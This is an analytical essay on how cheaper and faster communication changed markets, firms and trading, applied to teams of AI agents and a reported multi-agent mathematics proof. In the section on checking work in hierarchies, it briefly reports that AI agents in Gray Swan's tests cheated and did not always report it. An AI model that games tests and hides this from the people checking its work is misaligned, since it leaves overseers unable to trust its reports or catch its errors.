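Jensen's model shows what remains of a price gap when news costs nothing. Take a boat with a catch of *x* kilograms that could sail to another market at a cost of *τ*, where the price is higher by *p* per kilogram if fish are plentiful at home and scarce there. The crew can find out by phone, at a cost of *s*. From the size of its own catch, it puts the chance that fish are plentiful at home at *q*, and the other market is equally likely to have many fish or few. The call is worth making if

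(*q*/2)(*xp* − *τ*) > *s*.

As *s* falls, more boats call and change course, which shrinks *p*. But even when *s* is zero, *p* falls only to *τ*/*x*, the cost of moving a kilogram of fish. In Jensen's example, taking 300 kilograms of sardines 30 kilometres uses 450 rupees of fuel, so prices can still differ by 1.5 rupees a kilogram, a gap that cheaper fuel would narrow but a faster phone would not.

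Cotton merchants still had to predict prices because their cargo took time to arrive. A merchant whose news was *l* days old, and whose cargo would take *k* days to arrive, had to predict the price *l* + *k* days ahead of his latest information. Before the cable, news crossed the ocean at the same speed as the cotton, so with a voyage of about ten days he had to predict about 20 days ahead. The cable shortened that to 11.3 days. Even instant news could not have shortened it below the ten days of the voyage.

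Steinwender estimates that the yearly loss from misdirected cotton fell by 87% after the cable opened. The remaining loss was worth only about 1.3% of exports, roughly what merchants would have gained from knowing future demand perfectly, which they could not learn by cable. A trader can still profit from hearing the news a second before his rivals, but this mostly takes money from them and does not get cotton to a mill any sooner.

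The telegraph also had a large effect on investment, which doesn't have to wait for cargo to arrive. Wache (2023) estimates that the new cables more than doubled the flow of capital from Britain to the countries they reached, with a stronger effect on lending to businesses than to governments. The speed of investment is more likely to be limited by how quickly people can judge a borrower.

### How far this applies to AI agents

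Human institutions already have email, so AI agents cannot repeat the gain of 1866 just by sending messages faster. Most of the remaining delay comes from people, who take hours or days to read a message and decide what to do. Agents could shorten that delay a great deal. Suppose a piece of work takes a day and then waits another day for a colleague's answer. A colleague who answered within a minute would nearly halve the total time. Cutting that minute to a millisecond would save less than 0.1% of the remaining time. An agent team should therefore gain most where work now waits for a reply, and little where doing or testing the work takes most of the time.

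The traders also had reasons to believe what they heard. New York and Liverpool used the same grades of cotton, so "middling American" meant the same thing in both ports. The prices came from central exchanges and appeared in newspapers, so a merchant didn't have to take one seller's word for them. Merchants usually had relatives or other representatives on both sides of the ocean. In Kerala, fishermen and buyers rarely broke deals made at sea, because they needed a good reputation. Buyers could also inspect the goods when they arrived.

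Agents that trade standard goods at public prices would have much of this. Agents that share half-finished work have less, because anyone can look up a price, but somebody has to run a program or read a proof to confirm a message that it is correct. A quick inspection can also miss a subtle error in a program or proof, though it is enough to judge a basket of sardines.

Fishing crews in Kerala could also have used their phones to tell each other where the fish were, but Jensen found no sign that they did. This was partly because a position at sea was hard to describe and the fish might have moved before another boat arrived. A crew with a good catch also had a reason to lie, and the others could not easily check. Phones did spread prices well, because a buyer who wanted fish gained by making an honest offer.

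If one owner had run the whole fleet and the crews had cared only about the total catch, they would have had no reason to hide a good spot. Wei Dai expects that copies of one AI serving one person would likewise have no reason to hide information from each other. Agents working for rival owners would have much the same reason to hide it as the fishermen did, however fast they could communicate.

Neither study compares a market with another way of organising the same trade. In both, markets worked better once people could communicate faster, and AI agents would have to beat those improved markets. Jensen notes in a footnote that a fully informed planner might still do better than fishermen with phones, for instance by saving the fuel used when two boats sail past each other to sell in each other's home waters. But there was little left for a planner to correct once phones had arrived, because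 prices in two markets of the same region then differed by more than the cost of the trip only 3% to 8% of the time, down from more than half.

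## Railways, factories and cheaper communication inside firms

Cotton merchants used the telegraph to trade with each other, while American railway companies used it to direct their own employees. The railways also became the first businesses to hire large numbers of salaried managers. Their hierarchies grew as communication became faster, which counts against the idea that quicker communication makes managers unnecessary.

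### Managers on the railways

Most early American railways had a single track, so trains going in opposite directions could pass only where one could pull aside. On 5 October 1841, two passenger trains on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts collided head-on, killing two people and injuring seventeen. The company then divided its line into sections, put managers in charge of each and set out who answered to whom. In *The railroads* (2012), a chapter from his book *The Visible Hand* (1977), the historian Alfred Chandler treats railways as the first modern business enterprises and gives organisational as well as technological reasons.

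The first American telegraph line opened only in 1844, too late to explain what the Western did, but the telegraph soon changed what railway managers could decide. By the usual account, Charles Minot, the superintendent of the Erie Railroad, was on a train in 1851 that had to wait for a late one coming the other way. He telegraphed ahead to have the other train held and told his driver to go on. The driver thought this so dangerous that he refused, so Minot drove the train himself. Crews in that position had previously had only the rulebook to go by, but with the telegraph, somebody many miles away who knew where both trains were could decide for them.

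Minot's successor, Daniel McCallum, thought that long railways cost more per mile to run than short ones because their owners had organised them badly. The superintendent of a fifty-mile line could know all his employees and deal with most problems in person, but nobody could do that on a five-hundred-mile line. McCallum split the Erie into geographical divisions, each under a superintendent who sent detailed reports to headquarters. He also drew what may have been the first organisation chart in American business, and other large railways copied his system.

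It is hard to tell how much of this hierarchy was due to the telegraph and how much to the length of the lines. Even on the Erie and the Pennsylvania Railroad, managers resisted relying on the telegraph until decades after the Civil War. This history shows at most that fast messages let one office run a long railway, and that doing so took many managers.

Elsewhere in the economy, the telegraph strengthened both firms and markets. Yates (1986), in *The Telegraph's Effect on Nineteenth Century Markets and Firms*, starts from the premise that markets need more messages than firms do, because of the transaction costs Coase described, so cheaper messages should help markets more. But the telegraph and the railway also joined local markets into national ones. Manufacturers with more customers could afford mass production, and many then took over their own distribution because independent agents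 could not handle the volume.

According to Yates, the product determined which effect was stronger. Wheat and company shares are easy to describe and useful to many buyers, so national exchanges developed to trade them. Specialised machines are hard to describe and suit few buyers, so firms were more likely to handle them internally. The meatpackers Swift and Armour built their own distribution for a different reason. Their meat would spoil unless somebody matched each shipment from the Midwest to a buyer in the East. By the same reasoning, AI agents would buy standard services from outsiders and keep hard-to-specify work inside one team.

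### Garicano's model of who asks whom

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), by the economist Luis Garicano, presents a theory of why cheaper communication can lead to more centralised decisions. In its model, workers face both common and rare problems, and teaching every worker to solve all of them would be expensive. A worker who is stuck can ask a manager, but this takes up the manager's time even if the manager doesn't know the answer.

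The most efficient arrangement, known as management by exception, is for workers to learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones up. If they learned the rare problems instead, they would have to ask for help all day. This arrangement is needed only when it is hard to tell in advance who has the answer. Someone with a dead socket can go straight to an electrician, but the parents in Becker and Murphy's example don't know what is wrong with their child, so they start with a general pediatrician.

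Let *F* be the share of problems that workers can solve, and let *h* be the time a manager needs for each question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem. Each worker then takes up *h*(1 − *F*) of a manager's time, so one manager can serve

1 / (*h*(1 − *F*))

workers. If workers solve 80% of problems and each question takes 0.1, the answer is 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50. If each question takes half as long, it is 100.

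That second figure assumes that the firm goes on training its workers as before, and usually it will not want to. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, use a simplified version of the model to show why. Put all the problems in a list, with the most common first, and suppose that workers learn the list as far as point *z*. Let *f*(*z*) be how often the problem at that point comes up. If *a* is the cost of learning the whole list and *w* is a manager's wage, the firm should go on training workers until

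*a* = *h* × *f*(*z*) × (*a* + *w*).

The left side is the rate at which further training raises the cost of a worker. The right side is the rate at which that training saves managers' time. This time costs *a* + *w* because managers have to learn the whole list and be paid.

When communication costs less (*h* falls), the two sides balance at a more common problem. Firms therefore stop training workers earlier, workers ask for help more often, and managers make more of the decisions. When knowledge costs less to acquire (*a* falls), the left side shrinks by more than the right, because the manager's wage stays the same. Firms then train workers to handle rarer problems, and workers make more of the decisions themselves.

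The effect on the number of workers per manager is less clear. The 60% and 90% figures in the table are only examples of how a firm might change its training.

| What changes | Problems workers solve | Manager's time per question | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 0.1 | 50 |
| Asking gets cheaper, training stays the same | 80% | 0.05 | 100 |
| Asking gets cheaper, the firm trains workers less | 60% | 0.05 | 50 |
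| Knowledge gets cheaper, the firm trains workers more | 90% | 0.1 | 100 |

A company that halves its communication costs may therefore keep as many managers as before but have them make more of the decisions. Bloom and colleagues note that ambassadors once decided on war and peace because asking their government took too long, but now mostly pass on its decisions. In their contrasting example, nurses with better access to medical information can treat many complaints that used to need a doctor.

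Message speed is also only a small part of *h*. A telegram arrives much sooner than a letter, but the manager still has to understand the question and explain the answer. Railways could save some of that time by giving everyone the same forms, rules and reporting dates, a major theme of JoAnne Yates's later book, *Control through Communication* (1989).

Passing problems up seems to be quite valuable when people do it well. Garicano and Hubbard's *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* uses data on the earnings and organisation of American lawyers to estimate that hierarchy raises the profession's output by at least 30%. The estimate comes from fitting a version of the model to the data, so it depends on the model being roughly right. Still, it suggests that human institutions already benefit greatly from dividing work by difficulty, and agent teams would have to improve on that.

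### A test in about a thousand factories

To test whether the two kinds of technology have opposite effects, Bloom and colleagues used a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers in manufacturing firms with 50 to 5,000 employees. They matched around 1,000 of these firms, in the United States and seven European countries, to separate records of each firm's software and networks.

The interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products and sales. They also asked whether workers set their own pace and divided tasks among themselves, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager.

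Two technologies served as proxies for easier access to knowledge. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems put a company's data on orders, stocks, machine failures and finances in one place, which should help plant managers decide for themselves. Computer-aided design and manufacturing software should help workers on the factory floor do the same. The proxy for easier communication was private data lines linking a company's sites, called intranets in the study.

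Plant managers in firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP) software had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy than others, and those in firms with intranets had about 0.19 less. In factories with design and manufacturing software, workers had more autonomy and plant managers had more people reporting to them. Workers in firms with intranets had less autonomy, but that estimate was too uncertain to be strong evidence.

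The two technologies' opposite effects matter because they are hard to explain with other theories. Both technologies should have given plant managers more freedom if they mainly helped plants coordinate with each other, and less if they mainly helped headquarters monitor what was going on. To check whether incentives were the real explanation, Bloom and colleagues also allowed for the share of a plant manager's pay that came as a bonus, and the results barely changed.

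However, firms choose their own technology, and a firm that already trusts its plant managers might be more willing to buy ERP. To deal with this, Bloom and colleagues used two factors that affect what firms buy but should not otherwise affect who makes the decisions. One was a firm's distance from Walldorf in Germany, the home of the leading ERP supplier, SAP, since nearby firms were more likely to have ERP. The other was the price of data lines, which differed between countries because of regulation. Used separately, both gave results in the same direction as the main ones. When they were used together, only the ERP effect remained even weakly significant, so the evidence that intranets cause centralisation is weaker than the evidence that the two are correlated.

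I expect the labels to be the hardest part to apply to other technologies. An ERP system gives data to the plant manager, but it can give the same data to headquarters, and similar systems at Walmart and Mrs. Fields moved decisions to headquarters. The survey recorded who made decisions, but not whether the factories made better goods, spent less or finished sooner. It is good evidence that communication technology changes how firms are organised, but it doesn't show which way of organising them works best.

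### What the model predicts for AI

AI lowers both costs. A worker who can ask a language model needs less training, which reduces *a*, and a model that summarises a question before a manager sees it reduces *h*. The formula for training depends mostly on the ratio between them. If *a* and *h* both halve, and learning costs little compared with a manager's wage, workers should still solve about the same share of problems, while each manager serves about twice as many workers. AI would then make management cheaper without moving decisions up or down. Whether AI centralises firms depends on which cost falls faster, and the theory doesn't predict which will.

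*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) instead has AI agents fill the jobs in Garicano's hierarchy. In the model, people who know less do routine work, and those who know more become "solvers", who help with the exceptions. The AI agents all know the same amount, there are more of them than people could supervise, and the time it takes to help someone stays fixed.

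The predictions depend on how much the AI knows and whether it can work alone. If it can work alone but knows only as much as today's routine workers, the best human solvers switch to supervising AI, and some routine workers move up to take their place. The people who know least lose, because they compete with AI and get help from less able colleagues. If the AI can work alone and knows as much as today's solvers, it answers the questions and some human solvers go back to routine work. The least and the most knowledgeable people gain, and those in between can lose. AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable most, but total output is lower because some of the computing power goes unused.

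The evidence for this is still mostly anecdotal, as Ide and Talamàs acknowledge. Junior analysts in investment banks see less of senior partners now that AI does some of their work, and after ChatGPT came out, employers advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones. Both fit the case where AI does routine work, but many other things affect job adverts.

In the model, the time a human supervisor has for questions limits how much she can add to her team's output. An expert who can solve every problem might need 0.1 of a period for each question. If her AI agents solve 80% of problems alone, she can handle the questions from 50 agents, who would produce 40 units without her and 50 with her. If better agents solve 98%, she can handle the questions from 500, who would produce 490 units without her and 500 with her. She adds ten units in both cases because she has time for only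 ten questions, but her share of the team's output falls from 20% to 2%. Faster messages between the agents would not increase what she adds, which would rise only if problems took less time to explain to her.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, no firm would use AI both as worker and as solver, because a copy that is stuck gains nothing by asking another copy with the same knowledge. This theory of hierarchy therefore does not support Patel's idea of a company made up entirely of AI copies, however quickly the copies communicate. Such a company would need another reason to have managers, such as the need to split up a large task, or the fact that copies working on different things have seen different information.

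Hierarchy comes back if the agents differ in cost. Suppose a small model costs $1 a problem and solves 80% of them, while a large one costs $20 and solves them all. Trying the small model first and passing its failures to the large one costs an average of 1 + 0.2 × 20 = $5 a problem, a quarter of the cost of using the large model alone. Ide and Talamàs find that weaker AI can remain in use alongside stronger AI in this way if it uses much less computing power. However, the planner in an agent team usually does more than answer questions.

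The agents could also belong to separate firms. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict that AI will break up large companies in fast-changing fields, with many small specialist agents selling their services through a shared standard. Each supplier would then need to work with the standard rather than with every other supplier. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds this kind of infrastructure, so they have an interest in the prediction. They say it would fail unless the cost of checking a job grows more slowly than the number of suppliers working on it. They also accept that AI can make large firms cheaper to run.

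Checking matters just as much in Garicano's hierarchy, because workers have to know they are stuck before they can ask for help. Ide and Talamàs assume that workers do know this, that everyone can see how much everyone else knows, and that nobody has aims of their own. But language models often give a wrong answer without detecting the error, and the agents that cheated in Gray Swan's tests did not always report it.

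In the earlier example, an expert supports 50 agents that solve 80% of their problems. If the agents notice only half of their failures, they ask her half as many questions, so she seems able to serve 100 agents and the team looks twice as productive. But a tenth of the team's answers are wrong. To catch those errors, she has to check the 90% of answers that the agents believe are right. If each check takes half as long as answering a question, and she then solves the problems they got wrong, she has time for only about 15 agents.

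## Trading at machine speed

In a hierarchy, faster messages help only as much as the manager's attention allows. Electronic financial markets mostly escape this limit, because programs read prices, choose trades and send orders without human approval. The programs' owners are rivals, as the cotton merchants were, so these markets offer more than twenty years of evidence on what happens when machines with different aims respond to one another faster than people can follow.

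Most of these programs are far simpler than AI agents and far faster. By 2011, trading programs typically took seven milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to close a price gap between Chicago and New York. A language model that writes 78 tokens a second needs about 13 milliseconds for each token.

### Getting there first

High-frequency trading uses fast programs to buy and sell in large numbers, usually without holding anything for long. One common strategy involves two investments that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The E-mini is a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and SPY is a fund whose shares trade on exchanges near New York. Their prices should move together.

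Suppose the E-mini rises. For a few milliseconds, some offers to sell SPY are still at the old price. The first program to reach them buys SPY cheaply, sells the E-mini at its new price and keeps the difference. Many of those offers come from market makers, firms that offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and profit from the gap, called the spread. A market maker will try to cancel its old offer as soon as the E-mini moves. But the exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so if nine rivals are as fast as the market maker, one of them will reach the offer before it is cancelled nine times out of ten.

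Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured how long these openings lasted. As traders competed to be faster, the median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the median profit hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points, or $4 for each E-mini contract. There were about 800 openings a day, more when prices were volatile, and they estimated the total profit available from this one pair of investments at around $75 million a year.

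Traders spent heavily on speed. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a $300 million private project from 2010 to lay a straighter fibre-optic cable between Chicago and the New York area. The cable cut a signal's round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links were soon faster. The speed of light limits the round trip to a minimum of about eight milliseconds.

### Who gains from a faster trader

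The private return to speed is what a trader gains by being faster than others, while the social return is the net gain to everyone, including those who lose. In a race for a fixed prize, the private return can be large while the social return is close to zero.

The model in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* shows where the prize comes from. In a simplified version, investors make *m* trades a minute, of one share each, and the market maker earns *h* cents on each trade (half the spread). The price jumps by *d* cents *k* times a minute, and whoever catches the old offer gains *d* − *h* at the market maker's expense. If *N* equally fast firms take part, the market maker earns

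*mh* − *k*(*d* − *h*)(*N* − 1)/*N*,

and each firm trying to catch its offers earns *k*(*d* − *h*)/*N*. Since firms can choose either role, competition makes the two equally profitable, which gives

*mh* = *k*(*d* − *h*).

This equation doesn't include the number of firms or their speed. With four trades a minute and one jump of 10 cents, *h* is 2 cents, so investors pay 8 cents a minute. Eight firms can afford to compete if fast equipment costs each of them 1 cent a minute, and four can if it costs 2 cents. In both cases investors pay the same 8 cents, and the firms spend all of it on speed.

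The cost to investors in real markets is small on each trade but large in total. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) analysed 2.2 billion messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange from 43 days in 2015. Ordinary market data record only the winner of a race, but these messages included the losers' failed orders and cancellations. A typical large share had about one race a minute, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The races amounted to a tax of roughly 0.5 basis points on trading, or $5 for every $100,000 traded. Without them, trading costs from the spread and from moving the price would be 17% lower.

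Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake across the world's stock markets, extrapolating from one exchange to many others. Some of that money is probably profit rather than waste, because there are few serious competitors: six firms accounted for over 80% of wins and losses.

### What automation improved

Machines have also made trading cheaper for investors. The best evidence comes from a change at the New York Stock Exchange in early 2003. Until then, market makers called specialists, each responsible for particular shares, sent out the best current prices by hand. The exchange replaced this step with software that updated the price whenever the list of orders changed. Because some shares got the software earlier than others, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) could compare shares with and without it in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*

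Spreads on large companies' shares narrowed after the change, mainly because market makers lost less to better-informed traders. In a 2007 draft of the study, the effect on smaller companies was not statistically significant, perhaps because the test was weaker for them. The firms offering to trade also kept part of the gain, possibly because few of them had good programs yet. Still, the change allows a rare direct comparison of people and machines, because software took over one task while the rest of the institution stayed much the same.

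Fast traders also help prices reflect news. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found that, even on the most volatile days, fast traders tend to buy before lasting price rises, sell before lasting falls, and trade against temporary pricing errors. But these traders predicted price changes only a few seconds ahead. An investor benefits if the price is right when she trades, but a company deciding whether to build a factory gains nothing from having the right price a few seconds sooner.

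Investors can be better off than they were with specialists and still pay for a race that does nothing for them. Much of the benefit came from replacing a person who took seconds, while much of the later spending went on beating another machine by less than a thousandth of a second. Aquilina and colleagues compare today's markets with equally automated ones that have no races, not with human trading floors, so their findings are compatible with these benefits.

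### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Fast programs can also disrupt a market without any of them malfunctioning. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of them in the next fifteen, though no economic news explained either movement.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulators of futures and shares. Prices had been falling all day amid bad news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute,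 whatever the price. It finished in about twenty minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts, but these firms avoid holding much, so they soon began selling too. With few other buyers, they passed the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

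Such a loop can grow without limit. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, not counting those the program sells. If each contract the program sells changes hands once, its sales settle at about 990 a minute. If each changes hands ten times within the minute, they settle at 9,000. If each changes hands twelve times, its sales keep growing, because each contract sold adds enough volume to make the program sell more than one further contract.

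By 2:45:28, the remaining orders to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Many investors leave standing instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* that the exchange pauses trading if a chain of these sales would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading reopens with an auction, as it does each morning.

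The E-mini began to recover almost at once, but some individual shares kept falling. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. People checked the results only after the machines had finished, and officials then cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

### Rival explanations

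The Chicago Mercantile Exchange disputed the regulators' account, as Fortune (2016) reported. In 2015, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders he meant to cancel so as to mislead other traders about supply. He admitted spoofing the following year. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his main program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on the day of the crash but sold only 81 contracts. Its orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders.

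But Sarao probably did not cause the crash. The program's orders were gone by 2:40 p.m., about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the full record of orders, millisecond by millisecond, and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no effect on later prices. They think the fund's large sale in an already nervous market is enough to explain the crash. But they can't rule out that some programs reacted to Sarao's orders, because nobody outside the trading firms knows what signals those programs used.

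Whether the fast traders were to blame depends partly on what one expects of them. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2010 draft that these traders had made the fall worse without starting it. In the later version, they stress that the fast traders traded in the same way during the crash as on the previous three days. Together with slower firms in the same business, the fast traders never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Both conclusions can be true, because behaviour that is harmless in a busy market may do damage when real buyers have left.

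Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer suggestive evidence that trading between the E-mini and other markets broke down, which left the fund dependent on buyers in Chicago. If so, the traders who race to close price gaps are also useful because they let a seller in one market reach buyers in another. That benefit comes from the link itself, so a slightly slower one might have worked just as well.

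The evidence best supports the regulators' explanation, which combines a badly designed selling program with a shortage of buyers. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Testing each program on its own would probably not have revealed the danger, which depended on how the programs responded to each other. A team of AI agents could have the same problem if each responds to the others' activity by doing more. Sharing a goal would remove their motive for a wasteful race, but it would not prevent this feedback.

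### Slowing the machines on purpose

Trading halts are the older remedy. A pause interrupts the feedback loop between trading programs and gives buyers time to return. After the crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges to extend halts to individual shares, triggered by a large enough move in the share's price.

It is less certain that the five-second pause ended the 2010 crash. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades had been arriving later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began marking those trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. But the pause may also have let the data catch up, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

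Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 the new rules triggered more than a thousand pauses, many of them in funds. Because some prices were frozen while others kept moving, traders found it hard to work out what a fund was worth. A halt in one market helps less if traders need prices from that market to judge prices in another.

Budish and colleagues propose *frequent batch auctions* as a remedy for the race itself. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and match them all at a single price. A trader who was a tenth of a millisecond faster than a rival would benefit only if the news arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, or about one time in a thousand. When several programs tried to buy at the same outdated offer, they would have to outbid each other, which would bring the price close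 to the asset's new value and spare the market maker most of the loss.

Batching could also make the programs safer. In a letter to the CFTC, the same three economists argue that continuous markets are designed as if computers and communications were infinitely fast, whereas "frequent batching respects the limits of computers". Firms would have less reason to sacrifice reliable code for speed. When millionths of a second decide who gets a trade, a firm can lose it by running a safety check that takes that long, so competition discourages checks even when every firm would prefer its rivals to run more of them.

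The case for frequent batch auctions still rests mainly on theory, and most large stock exchanges trade continuously for most of the day. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections, which gives them a reason to keep traders competing on speed. For AI agents, the choice between the two designs will matter wherever their owners compete for something scarce. If a supplier gives its last delivery slot to the first agent that asks, every owner has a reason to pay for a faster agent. If the supplier instead collects requests for a minute and then chooses by price or need, a faster agent gains almost nothing, and customers wait at most a minute longer.

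## The Navier–Stokes proof by 10,000 agents

In September 2026, OpenAI put thousands of agents to work on a famous open problem in mathematics, and they solved it in under four days. Unlike trading programs, which respond to one another on behalf of rival owners, these agents had one owner and a shared aim.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a viscous fluid such as water or air moves. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wondered whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

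### Who decided what

On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones and a few other questions. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The researchers divided the agents into groups, and each agent could message only its own group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups had to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth and others that it can break down, so nobody had to guess the answer in advance.

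One of the easier questions concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked together on it for about 50 hours and proved that a singularity can form in such a fluid without any outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and switched the agents to a newer version of the model when it became available. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from every group and put them into new prompts.

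A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such prompts found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and to verify it.

People therefore decided which problems to attempt, how many agents to assign, when to move them and what to pass between groups. The agents did the mathematics. They may also have divided up the work inside each group, but OpenAI does not describe how. The arrangement was closer to a laboratory with human directors than to Patel's company without people.

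No human institute could have reassigned its staff like this. A number theorist needs years to become useful in fluid dynamics, but copies of a general model can change subject at once. Like most of the advantages Patel lists, this one does not depend on fast communication.

The agents also built on publicly available human work. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. They layered infinitely many well-behaved solutions to make one that breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the force they needed was not smooth. The remaining step was to find a similar construction with a smooth force.

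### Three messages an hour

While solving Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents had worked for all 88 hours, each would on average have sent 270 messages, or about three an hour, and written 13 million tokens. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel.

The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort grew from about 100 agents to 10,000, so the hourly rate is rough. If the Euler group started at the same time as the rest, the enlarged effort lasted only about 38 hours, and its agents averaged about seven messages an hour each. The totals may also include groups that failed. But the figure of 48,000 tokens per message does not depend on the number of agents or how long they worked.

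People can send three or even seven messages an hour, but they cannot write a short novel's worth of reasoning between one message and the next, as the agents did. Messages made up about 1% of what the agents wrote if the average message was 500 tokens long, and about 10% if it was 5,000. OpenAI did not publish the lengths or contents of the messages, so the true share is unknown.

On these figures, the agents cannot all have conferred with one another. Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one recipient, at least 94% of the pairs never exchanged any. If each message went to the whole group, every agent would have received more than eight a second. At 500 tokens per message, that would have filled a memory of a million tokens in about four minutes. The agents must have worked in smaller groups, relied on summaries, or ignored most of what they received.

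Still, rare messages can be valuable, since an agent that receives a missing lemma (a smaller result used in a larger proof) may save millions of tokens of work. The agents on Navier–Stokes sent more messages per token than those on the other problems, who wrote about 77,000 tokens for every message. This might mean that communication helped, or only that a larger group has more to discuss.

### What isolated agents might have done

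A large team can succeed without communicating at all. If one agent working alone has a probability *p* of finding a proof, the chance that at least one of *n* isolated agents finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 10,000 agents, that chance is 99.3% even if *p* is one in 2,000. Checking the proofs in Lean would then identify the correct one, so messages between agents would have added almost nothing.

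Suppose instead that the proof needs three separate ideas, and that one agent in a hundred finds each. Only one agent in a million would find all three, so 10,000 isolated agents would have about a 1% chance of success. If they pooled their ideas, they would almost certainly have all three. But they would need to pool them only once or twice, so daily letters might do nearly as well as instant messages.

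The Navier–Stokes work looks more like the second case, since the winning group had received both the Euler result and insights from other groups. To find out how much the messages mattered, OpenAI would have to give isolated agents the same model, prompts and number of tokens. It has published no such run, and none in which a few agents used all 130 billion tokens. The second comparison matters because larger teams often use more tokens for the same work.

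OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates that the computing cost several million dollars. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

The nearest human comparison is Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had worked on related problems for almost a year. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of a singularity in the Euler equations with a force, and an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. Two salaries for a year would probably cost less than OpenAI's computing, but the pair took far longer and had not solved the full problem. They also used Claude and OpenAI's models extensively, so nobody has measured an unaided human team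 on this task either.

### Fermat's theorem and the finite simple groups

Two other large projects formalised known proofs, which means rewriting them in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents formalised a simplified version of his proof in 11 days, while a researcher occasionally told them what to prioritise.

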